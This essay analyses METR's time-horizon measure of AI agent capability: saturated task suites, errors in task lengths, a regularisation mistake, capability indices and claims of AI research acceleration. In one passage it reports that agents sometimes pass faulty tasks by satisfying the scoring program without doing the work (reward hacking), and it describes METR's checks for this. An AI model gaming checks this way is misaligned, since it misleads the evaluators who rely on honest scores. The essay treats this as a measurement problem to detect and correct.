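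Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks, such as finding a particular bug, tend to have definite solutions, while much office work can be done acceptably in many ways. Subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference, since computing and mathematical jobs had a slope of 0.29 per tenfold increase, almost the same as the average.

The format of the tasks may explain some of this. Each prompt had to contain all the information a model needed, and answers could not exceed 700 words. If a job takes someone a week because they have to find documents, talk to colleagues and fix earlier mistakes, a version that fits in one prompt may leave out most of that work. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks exclude work with outside files and repeated exchanges with other people. Their results are good evidence about writing a usable answer from a complete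 brief, but weaker evidence about carrying out a week-long project.

Even so, the study shows how a flat curve can make a horizon trend look fast. Success on any given task rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, yet the length of task that leading models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which looks like strong support for METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. The rise in success is about 0.36 a year in log-odds. Dividing that by a slope of 0.08 per doubling of task length gives four or five doublings a year, whereas dividing it by 0.6 gives one doubling every 20 months. Mertens and colleagues warn that an almost flat curve can produce an extremely short doubling time with practically no additional automation, so they prefer to report the change in success rates.

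The critics' claim about "any benchmark" is therefore right in one respect, and it is a reason not to rely on the trend line alone. Benchmarks on which task length barely matters can also produce horizons that grow exponentially, and those horizons double faster than the rest. METR's rule would have excluded the office tasks because their slope is far below the minimum of 0.25. The slope on METR's own suite is well above that minimum.

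### Checking a new benchmark

Before accepting a horizon trend from a new benchmark, a reader can check three things.

- **Range of lengths.** The tasks should cover many doublings, or nobody can tell whether length matters. Suppose the true slope is 0.6 and an agent attempts 100 unrelated tasks once each, with its horizon in the middle of their range. If the tasks cover ten doublings, the estimated slope will usually be between 0.4 and 0.8. If they cover only three, it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.1, which includes values that METR would reject. R² is a poor guide here because it rises with the range even when the slope stays the same.

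- **Slope.** The slope should come from results on individual tasks, or at least on groups of tasks with different lengths, and most models should have slopes above 0.25. A horizon calculated from a total score and an assumed slope hasn't passed this check. If the slope is too low, the percentage score is more informative.

- **Evenness.** Success should fall at a similar rate among short, medium and long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend estimating each task's difficulty from the AI results and plotting it against the logarithm of human time, where a flat stretch is easy to see. Equal multiples of the horizon don't represent equal progress across such a stretch, and a plot of ability is safer. The human times need the same scrutiny, especially if people timed the short tasks and experts guessed the long ones.

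## Recognising when a nearly solved task suite distorts the horizon

A suite can pass all three checks and still give misleading horizons once agents solve nearly everything in it. In January 2026, METR released TH1.1, a suite with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1. A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger suite as nearly saturated.

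### The last few points of the score

In the middle of a suite, each extra point of score lengthens the horizon by about the same factor. Near a full score, the factor grows quickly. The exact score formula gives these horizons on the suite from 1 to 1,024 minutes, with a slope of 0.7:

| Raw score | Horizon | Horizon ÷ longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 minutes | 0.03 |
| 80% | 5.6 hours | 0.3 |
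| 90% | 17 hours | 1 |
| 95% | 40 hours | 2.4 |
| 97% | 72 hours | 4 |
| 98% | 111 hours | 7 |
| 99% | 229 hours | 13 |

At a score of about 90%, the horizon is as long as the longest task. Any higher score gives a horizon longer than any task in the suite.

Suppose the suite has 100 tasks. Passing two more raises the horizon of an agent at 50% from 32 minutes to 37, but it raises the horizon of an agent at 97% from 72 hours to 229, or from under two working weeks to nearly six. With a fixed slope, the horizon depends only on the number of passes, so the second agent could gain those 157 hours by passing two three-minute tasks it used to fail.

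Once the horizon is well past the longest task, the formula reduces to

1 − S ≈ exp(−k(H − b)) / (kW)

where 1 − S is the share of tasks the agent fails and b is the base-2 logarithm of the longest task's length. Halving the failures adds (ln 2)/k to H, which is almost exactly one doubling of the horizon when k is 0.7. There is nothing wrong with this as mathematics, but it makes the horizon depend on a handful of failures. An agent that fails three tasks out of 100 could easily have failed one or five out of another 100 of the same kind. Its horizon would then have been 229 hours or 40.

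The slope also matters far more near the top of the suite than in the middle. At a score of 97%, the horizon is 35 hours if k is 1 and 584 hours if k is 0.4.

### Real and false ceilings

Ordinary benchmark scores have a ceiling, and models' scores bunch together near it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and the differences between them could be noise.

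Time horizons have no maximum, so they don't bunch together as benchmark scores do. As Lee explains, METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, to bracket the model's ability. When the model starts passing the hardest tasks, nothing limits the estimate from above, and the confidence interval widens.

Faulty tasks can still put a ceiling on horizons. Suppose 6.5% of the tasks in the 1-to-1,024-minute suite are impossible to pass, perhaps because the scoring program rejects correct answers. An agent that passes every other task would score 93.5%. With the slope fixed at 0.7, its horizon would be 29 hours. Every better agent would get the same horizon, so the trend line would go flat even though agents were still improving.

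The same faults distort shorter horizons much less. The suite would understate a true horizon of 32 minutes by about a fifth, but it would measure a true horizon of 72 hours as about 19 hours. A suite with a few broken tasks can therefore work well for years and then produce what looks like a slowdown.

If each agent has its own slope, as in METR's published figures, the estimated horizon can instead be too long. An agent that passes every fair task fails only on the broken ones, so it fails about as often on short tasks as on long ones. The best-fitting curve is then nearly flat and crosses 50% at an implausibly long task length or never. Horizons at very high success rates, by contrast, can be too short. In its January 2026 note on the measure's limitations, METR warns that a benchmark with a few bad tasks might saturate at 98%, in which case every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Measuring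 a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

Some faulty tasks are too easy to pass because an agent can satisfy the scoring program without doing the work, which is called reward hacking. On a long task, this lengthens the horizon. METR looks for reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before METR publishes a result. It also removed some flawed tasks when it built TH1.1, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

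### How failures on easy tasks lengthen the horizon

Strong agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of attempts at the 82 tasks of up to four minutes, and 94% at tasks between 16 minutes and about an hour. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from April 2026, argues that results on the very short tasks add almost nothing to what we know about the model's horizon. Those results should have little effect on METR's estimate, but a few failures among them had a large effect.

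When METR's analyst counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a pass, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, but its 80% horizon almost doubled, from about 70 minutes to over two hours. So the curve became steeper, with the slope rising from about 0.4 to about 0.65.

A few failures on very short tasks pull the fit towards a shallow slope because the fit selects the curve that makes the results most probable. On the steeper curve, with a horizon of 9 hours, the model should fail a two-minute task 0.5% of the time. On the shallower curve, with a horizon of 12 hours, it should fail 3% of the time, which makes a failure nearly six times as probable. METR gives the example of an agent that passes 90% of a set of tasks when the curve predicted 99.9%, which is enough to change the fit substantially.

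A shallow curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length than a steep one does, and 50% at a longer one. An older model would fail many long tasks, and those failures would stop the curve from extending too far to the right. Opus 4.6 failed few long tasks, and no task was longer than 30 hours, so the data only weakly constrained the curve at long task lengths.

### The regularisation mistake

The mistake in METR's regularisation, the penalty on extreme fitted values, had the same effect on strong models. Until 3 March 2026, the fit did not simply look for the most probable curve. It maximised

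C × (weighted log-likelihood) − k²

with C set to 10. Subtracting k² rewarded small slopes, so every agent's curve came out somewhat too shallow.

The effect depends on the agent's score. On the 1-to-1,024-minute suite, lowering the slope from 0.7 to 0.6 lengthens the horizon of an agent scoring 85% from 9.2 to 11 hours, shortens that of an agent scoring 15% by about a sixth, and leaves that of an agent scoring 50% unchanged. METR saw the same pattern in its own results, where the penalty tended to shorten weak models' horizons and lengthen strong models', making the trend look steeper than it was. METR corrected the mistake by raising C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it too small to matter.

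The same penalty had little effect on the best models' 50% horizons when those horizons fell in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths. It became important because the newest models' horizons had moved towards the top of that range.

### Claude Opus 4.6 under different analyses

METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only about 2.3 times the lower limit. The table of scores and horizons shows the same asymmetry, since raising the score from 90% to 95% multiplies the horizon by 2.4, while lowering it to 85% divides the horizon by only 1.8.

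The next table shows how the estimate changes with the analysis.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| With the regularisation mistake | About 14.5 hours |
| Corrected, as published | 12 hours |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | Roughly 10 to 11 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| One slope for all models | A little over 8 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
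| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Counting easy tasks as solved is a test of the method, and nobody proposes it as a better estimate. A reasonable analyst might have made the other changes from the start, and they all lower the estimate. The results all stay inside the published interval, though the last only just does. Anyone who had read the published result as "somewhere between 5 and 66 hours" would not have been misled, but most people remembered the 12-hour estimate.

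Leaving out the public tasks causes the largest single change in the horizon. Of the 228 tasks in METR's suite, 34 are public, including all five RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1. Without the public tasks, the 50% horizon changes by 5% to 10% for most models but falls by 40% for Claude Opus 4.6, largely because of RE-Bench. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of the time. Opus 4.6 passed three of those four every time and the fourth 86% of the time.

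A jump like that on public tasks could mean that the model had seen them in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised RE-Bench. The tasks involve optimisation, such as making a program run faster, and Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at that kind of work. METR therefore treats the result as an example of how much a few tasks can matter. Joel Becker of METR made the same point to Lee about an estimate of 14.5 hours, apparently from before the correction. He said that adding or removing one task might have changed it to something like 8 or 20 hours.

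Cotra reports that, of the 19 tasks METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. These results clearly show that it was a strong model, but they are much less informative about how far ahead of the previous model it was.

That matters for any claim about acceleration. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. If its horizon was 12 hours, the horizon had been doubling about every two months. If it was 7 hours 11 minutes, the doubling time was about four and a half months, even with the Opus 4.5 estimate unchanged. Both doubling times are fast, but the first would have been a sharp break from the trend, while the second would have been close to it.

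However, two models can differ in ability even if their intervals overlap. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat* criticises METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet because they overlap substantially, although everyone who used the two models could tell them apart. A METR researcher replied under the post that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, so the differences between models are generally significant. If METR had chosen harder long tasks, both models' horizons would have been shorter, but probably in the same order. The researcher agreed with the post's criticism about long tasks, and said that the real 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what TH1.1 could measure accurately.

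### How errors in task lengths inflate the top

METR's confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks but treat each task's length as exact, when it is only approximate. METR compared repeated human attempts at the same tasks, and compared researchers' estimates with measured times where it had both. About 80% of individual attempts were within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four.

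Errors in estimated task lengths don't cancel out at the long end of a suite, even when they run in both directions. If researchers have to guess the lengths of ten tasks that would each take a typical professional eight hours, some will go into the suite as three-hour tasks and some as 25-hour tasks. The tasks listed as longest will therefore tend to be ones whose lengths were overestimated, and an agent that can do eight hours' work will get credit for 25.

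The errors also put some tasks in the wrong order of length. An agent seems to fail some three-hour tasks and pass some 25-hour ones, so its success rate appears to fall more gradually with task length than it really does. This makes the fitted curve shallower, which again lengthens the 50% horizon for a strong model.

METR's analyst tried two ways of finding out how much this matters. The simpler one was to cap all task lengths at eight hours, on the grounds that several tasks really do take at least that long. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%, and older models' horizons changed less. Some horizons remained above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't be the whole explanation for the long horizons. (A horizon above eight hours on the capped suite is entirely an extrapolation, though, since the suite no longer has any tasks that long.)

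In the other method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), the analyst added random errors of various sizes to the task lengths, refitted the horizons 200 times for each size, and looked at how the horizon grew as the errors grew. The analyst then extended that trend back to estimate the horizon with no errors in the task lengths. For Opus 4.6 the estimate was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure. For models before Opus 4.5, the adjustment made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon.

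With one slope for all models, the adjustment lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. This suggests that the errors distort the horizon mainly by flattening the curve, which a shared slope largely prevents. Two methods that had disagreed by more than three hours ended up 13 minutes apart. This agreement is a fairly good reason to use a shared slope when a suite is nearly solved, in addition to its better predictions.

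The size of the adjustment is very uncertain. Adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR's analyst estimated that the adjustment would reduce the leading models' horizons by around 30%, but could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%. A separate reanalysis by ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

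### Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour limit

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its plot and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the TH1.1 task suite. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that METR described the model as at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and METR stopped giving precise estimates above that length.

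The limit is below the length of the suite's longest tasks, about 30 hours, because five tasks are too few to measure an agent's success rate precisely. If an agent passes about half of them, the standard error of its success rate is 22 percentage points. With a slope of 0.6, success near the horizon falls by about 15 points per doubling of task length, so an error of 22 points shifts the estimated horizon by about one and a half doublings, or nearly a factor of three, in either direction. More runs of the same five tasks would hardly help, since Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs of a task usually all pass or all fail. METR's curve gives a more precise estimate because it also uses results from shorter tasks, but that estimate depends on the shape of the curve.

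*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a forecaster's analysis of Mythos Preview, estimates the model's horizon at 87 hours by scaling up Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. That is nearly three times the length of METR's longest tasks. The uncertainty in the Opus 4.6 figure also carries over to the estimate. The same multiplication gives 38 hours from the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval and about 480 from the top. The post has some separate evidence that the horizon exceeded 40 hours, because Anthropic reported that the model had completed two out of three AI research tasks that would take an expert longer than that. This gives the forecast some support, but three tasks are too few to measure the horizon well.

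An 80% horizon stays within the range of task lengths the suite covers for longer than a 50% horizon does. A forecaster quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, a LessWrong page about the model, estimates that the best public models have an 80% horizon of a bit over an hour, a length at which METR has plenty of tasks. The forecaster still expects fairly niche tasks to dominate this figure more and more, because strong models will continue to fail them. Errors in task lengths and failures on easy tasks also bias the 80% horizon downwards. It is a useful check on the 50% horizon, but not an independent one, because both come from the same fitted curve.

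Saturation also leaves gaps in the plot. When Metavert read METR's data file on 6 October 2026, the last logged update was from 8 May. METR's page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. METR has since moved to TH2, its suite with longer tasks.

Omitting unreliable points from the trend line is sensible, but the rule for choosing them can bias the line. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, follows METR's rule of omitting every model whose measured 50% horizon exceeds 16 hours. Suppose three models released in the same month all have true horizons of 16 hours, but noise gives them measured horizons of 8, 20 and 35. The rule keeps only the model measured at 8 hours, which pulls the end of the line down. Omitting every model released after the first one to exceed the limit would avoid most of this bias,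 because selection would then depend mainly on release dates.

### Signs of a distorted trend

Most of these problems affect the newest models far more than the older ones, so they change the slope at the end of a trend line, where people look for acceleration or a slowdown. The table shows which way each problem is likely to push the end of the line.

| Sign | How to check | Effect on the trend |
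|---|---|---|
| Few tasks are as long as the newest horizons | Count the tasks at or above the horizon; TH1.1 had five of 16 hours or more | Unpredictable |
| The upper limit of the interval is much further away than the lower one | Compare them as ratios; for Opus 4.6 they were 5.5 and 2.3 | Unpredictable, with larger errors upwards |
| One small group of tasks accounts for a new model's lead | Leave the group out and refit | Unpredictable |
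| The newest models have shallower curves than older ones | Refit with one slope for all models | Up |
| Strong models fail a few very easy tasks | Count those tasks as solved; the horizon should not get shorter | Up |
| The longest tasks have estimated lengths | Cap the lengths, or adjust for errors in them | Up |
| Successive models all fail the same few tasks | Have a skilled person check that each task can be passed | Down with a shared slope; often up with separate slopes |
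| The trend line omits models above a certain horizon | Refit with a cut-off by release date | Down |

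## Extending the trend beyond a solved task suite

METR doesn't trust horizons above 16 hours on TH1.1, and the best models have passed that point. One way to continue the plot is to add longer tasks. Another is to combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which doesn't require knowing how long humans take on each task. METR's November 2026 update includes both a new task suite, TH2, and its own capability index, MCI.

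### What changed when METR enlarged the suite

In TH1.1, its first extension, METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks since the 2025 paper, removed 15 old tasks and revised 53. Most of the changes to old tasks fixed confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or openings for reward hacking.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
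| Of these, tasks with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using TH1 results for the earliest models |
| Doubling time since 2023 (95% interval) | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The suite gained 17 long tasks but lost one of the few that METR had timed people on, so the lengths of 26 of its 31 long tasks are estimates. The extra tasks narrowed the confidence intervals. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon. But the intervals are calculated as if every task length were exact, so they overstate the gain in precision.

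The recent trend became steeper because horizon estimates fell for the oldest models and rose for the newest. They fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The doubling time since 2023 therefore fell by a fifth mostly because the tasks changed. A change of that size between TH1.1 and TH2 would not be good evidence that AI progress had sped up.

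### Why longer tasks are a real test

On TH1, Opus 4.5 had a raw score of 75% and a horizon of 289 minutes. Unlike the raw score, the horizon can be used to predict how the model would do on a new set of 32-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, METR's curve gives a predicted success rate of about 16%. If length had nothing to do with difficulty, the model should pass about 75% of the new tasks, as it did on the old suite.

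A time horizon can add information to a score most clearly by predicting how AIs will do on new tasks. Before any AI attempts a task, researchers can time people on it or estimate how long they would take. The fitted curve then gives a predicted success rate for a task of that length, which may prove wrong once AIs are tested.

TH1.1 tested such predictions only weakly. The new horizons generally fell inside the old confidence intervals, but 155 of the 228 tasks had also been in TH1, so large disagreements were unlikely. METR also added tasks within the old range of lengths, which ends at about 30 hours. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, so the new curve predicts a 59% chance of success on tasks where the old one predicted 50%. That error is tolerable when predicting success, though it looks large on a plot of horizons.

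A suite of much longer tasks could test the curve properly and settle some of the disagreement over Claude Opus 4.6. METR's published fit gives that model a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of about 0.4, which implies 33% success on 40-hour tasks. A fit with one slope for all models gives about 8 hours and a slope near 0.6, which implies 20%. Distinguishing between these two success rates with reasonable confidence would take roughly 50 unrelated tasks of that length.

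Timing people on that many long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. Having researchers estimate the times is far cheaper, which helps explain why so many of the long tasks have estimated times.

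### How TH2 compares with the earlier trend

Besides much longer tasks, TH2 includes more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment and colleagues also include diagnostics for the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended such checks a month earlier for suites that add longer tasks.

We can compare GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week with what the TH1.1 trends would have predicted. Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a corrected horizon of just under five hours.

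| TH1.1 trend | Doubling time | Projected horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 34 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 84 hours |

A working week is about 40 hours, so the trend since 2023 gave a good forecast. GPT-6 Astra came out less than a year after Opus 4.5, so the actual pace was slightly faster than this comparison suggests. Raw scores could not have produced such a forecast. Adding 20 points a year would have raised Opus 4.5's 75% to 95%, without indicating how the next models would do on a different suite.

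The forecast still depends on the human times. If the estimates for TH2's longest tasks were twice as long as they should be, the true horizon would be 20 hours, not 40. The horizon would then have doubled about every 180 days since Opus 4.5 instead of every 120, and the trend since 2019 would have predicted it best. ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times are robust to errors in the human times gives little reassurance here, because the longest tasks affect the newest models' horizons most.

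Cotra expected faster growth. After Opus 4.6's results in early 2026, she guessed that by the end of the year agents would have a horizon of over 100 hours on the sort of software tasks METR uses, though she doubted that METR could write enough suitable tasks to measure it. A working week is well below her guess, but TH2's more open-ended tasks may account for part of the difference.

### Where length gives the wrong prediction

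METR had models design AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. This is a case where task length isn't enough to predict success. On METR's curve, with a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon should succeed at 80% of eight-hour tasks and 22% of month-long tasks. Unless METR asked for only a few designs, the curve would have predicted at least some successes.

The scoring is probably part of the reason. METR had already found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it. Code may pass its automated tests even if nobody could maintain it. An evaluation has no comparable set of tests to pass, so the researchers can only score it by their own judgement.

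Horizon estimates can also be too low for very precisely specified work. Cotra notes that by March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, and had moved a large game to a new platform. She thinks each would have taken one person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and people publicise successes more than failures, but even a few such successes would have been unlikely if agents had only a 12-hour horizon. Cotra suggests that they already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on tasks of this kind.

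A time horizon predicts success on longer tasks only if they share more than a subject with the tasks used to measure it. Whether they also have exact instructions and checkable answers matters at least as much.

### Long tasks that split into short ones

Cotra also questions whether length will still measure difficulty once tasks take several weeks. Several people couldn't sensibly split the debugging of one failing test, but they can work on separate parts of a month-long project, and planning how to divide the work often improves the result. Projects that take years of work nearly always consist of smaller ones.

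If every long project could be split cleanly into smaller tasks, an agent that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Some copies would manage the work and others would do the tasks. The time horizon would then rise sharply even though no individual agent had become much better.

Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project in ways that written plans don't capture. Dividing a six-month project into pieces that workers could do without that understanding might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, so they could do far more planning and record-keeping than human teams do.

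Even partial success would make difficulty rise more slowly with task length above a few weeks, as Nguyen and Fithian found it does between 2 and 30 minutes. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring long tasks by how many days a large team would need. This would shorten tasks that divide easily but leave those whose steps depend on one another long, because adding people barely speeds them up.

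### Linking benchmarks in a capability index

A capability index avoids the problem of timing long tasks by leaving human times out. An index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, usually called the ECI, assumes a relation between ability and score such as

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is a model's ability, D a benchmark's difficulty and α a slope for the benchmark. As in METR's formula, σ is the S-shaped function. A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of scores, which can have many gaps.

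The models that attempt more than one benchmark connect the scale. In this example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

| Model | Ability | Score on benchmark A (difficulty 0) | Score on benchmark B (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| Q | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| R | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| S | 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

Models R and S score almost the same on benchmark A but clearly differ on B. Models with scores on both benchmarks show how much harder B is, so the index can place P and S on the same scale even if P never attempts B and S never attempts A. The index can keep working after any one benchmark is solved, as long as some models have scores on both old and new benchmarks.

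The numbers for ability and difficulty are arbitrary. The predicted scores would stay the same if we added 100 to every ability and difficulty, or if we doubled them all and halved the slopes. A reader therefore can't interpret an ability of six without knowing the other models' abilities.

An index also can't predict scores on a benchmark that no model has attempted, because it estimates a benchmark's difficulty only from models' scores on it. A time horizon is meant to predict such scores in advance.

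### Converting index points into hours

To recover readable units, we can take the models that have both an index score and a horizon and fit a straight line:

log₂ h = p + qC

Here h is the horizon, and p and q are fitted constants. The equation uses a logarithm because METR's curve already uses log₂ h as a measure of ability. If the index and METR's suite measure the same ability, their scales can differ only in their zero point and unit size, which p and q correct for. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly perfect match of this kind on METR's own tasks, but a mixture of other benchmarks could easily match less well.

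If Q and R have horizons of 1 hour and 8 hours, for example, the two units of ability between them correspond to three doublings. S is another two units higher, so extending the line gives it a horizon of 64 hours without anyone running it on METR's tasks. That estimate is sensitive to how many doublings each unit above R is worth. At one doubling per unit, S would have a horizon of 32 hours, and at two, 128 hours.

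A close fit would support part of the critics' case, because benchmarks without human completion times would then contain enough information to reproduce the growth in horizons, up to the constant q. Human times would still be needed to express the horizons in hours. A close fit would also be evidence against the suspicion that METR's trend comes from its particular tasks.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that hours obtained this way badly mislead people. Extrapolating METR's horizons with the ECI gives the best models as of 1 September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam compares this with figures from OpenAI and Google for AI's performance on real work inside the companies. The extrapolated horizon is 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When Naam compares horizons for the same models, the ratios fall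 to 33 and 41.

Several things could produce ratios of that size. Real research is messier than METR's tasks, as METR stresses. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam lists among the responses to the post. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to pass 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that alone makes the 80% horizon five times shorter.

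The conversion may also overestimate horizons. METR's 50% horizons are usually four to six times as long as its 80% horizons, so Naam's 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon of roughly 110 to 160 hours. TH2 gives GPT-6 Astra about 40 hours. The two figures may describe different models, but the difference is a good reason to prefer horizons measured on long tasks to those estimated from a line fitted to shorter ones.

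Naam also found that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's plot predict. A fixed share of impossible tasks or a constant amount of mess would shorten every horizon but wouldn't slow growth this much. Four months is a short time, but if the gap keeps widening, METR's doubling time won't apply to this kind of work.

### Comparing the two approaches

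The index is better than time horizons for comparing models because it can include models that METR never ran, and because a single flawed benchmark affects it less than a few flawed long tasks affect a horizon. The mix of benchmarks still matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress had not sped up in the same way on WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools, but Epoch AI had too little early data on that benchmark to be confident.

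Horizons are much easier to understand than index scores, since "a working week" means something to people who have never seen the suite. But people may also take a week-long horizon literally, to mean that an agent could replace an employee for a week. Naam objects to this reading, which an index score is unlikely to prompt.

Both approaches depend on human times when their results are expressed in hours. An index can rank models and track their progress without human times. But p and q come from METR's horizons, so converting an index into hours carries over any errors in METR's task lengths and extends them. Timing people on even a modest number of long tasks would improve both approaches.

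### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

An index can show whether progress has sped up without being converted into hours. If ability used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20, the pace has doubled. That ratio stays the same if the index's zero or the size of a point changes. It also stays the same when points are converted linearly to log horizons, because a gain of twice as many points then corresponds to twice as many doublings of the time horizon.

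METR relied on this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic has an internal version of the ECI, the AECI, which covers models it hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the findings as showing that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The interval is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times.

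Later unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once and then continued at the old rate, because they stay on the steeper line. Mowshowitz says the public models alone would allow that explanation, with Anthropic's Mythos as the unusually large step. Adding the most recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the removed material includes METR's reasons for thinking AI's own contribution to research explains most of the faster pace. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

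If AI's help caused the twofold speed-up in progress, it would have had to speed up researchers' own work by much more. In Cotra's account, capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If both used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing at the old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments, so on a simple model their own work would have to speed up by the square of three, or about ninefold. Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9 times at the start and perhaps 10 times now, because ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

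Lewis's objection to capability scales applies fully to the AECI. If each of its newest points represented half as much progress as each older one, the measured doubling in pace would disappear.

METR's horizons offer a partial check, and they don't show the same acceleration. If horizons had been doubling every 131 days and the pace then doubled, a model released a year after Opus 4.5 should have a horizon of more than 230 hours, or nearly six working weeks. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about one working week. This may be because Anthropic's unreleased models are well ahead of the public ones, or because OpenAI has progressed more slowly than Anthropic. TH2's estimated lengths for the longest tasks could also be too short, or the AECI could exaggerate differences at the top of its scale. Running Anthropic's internal models from before and after October 2025 on TH2 would remove the first two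 explanations and show whether the horizons and the AECI still follow different trends.
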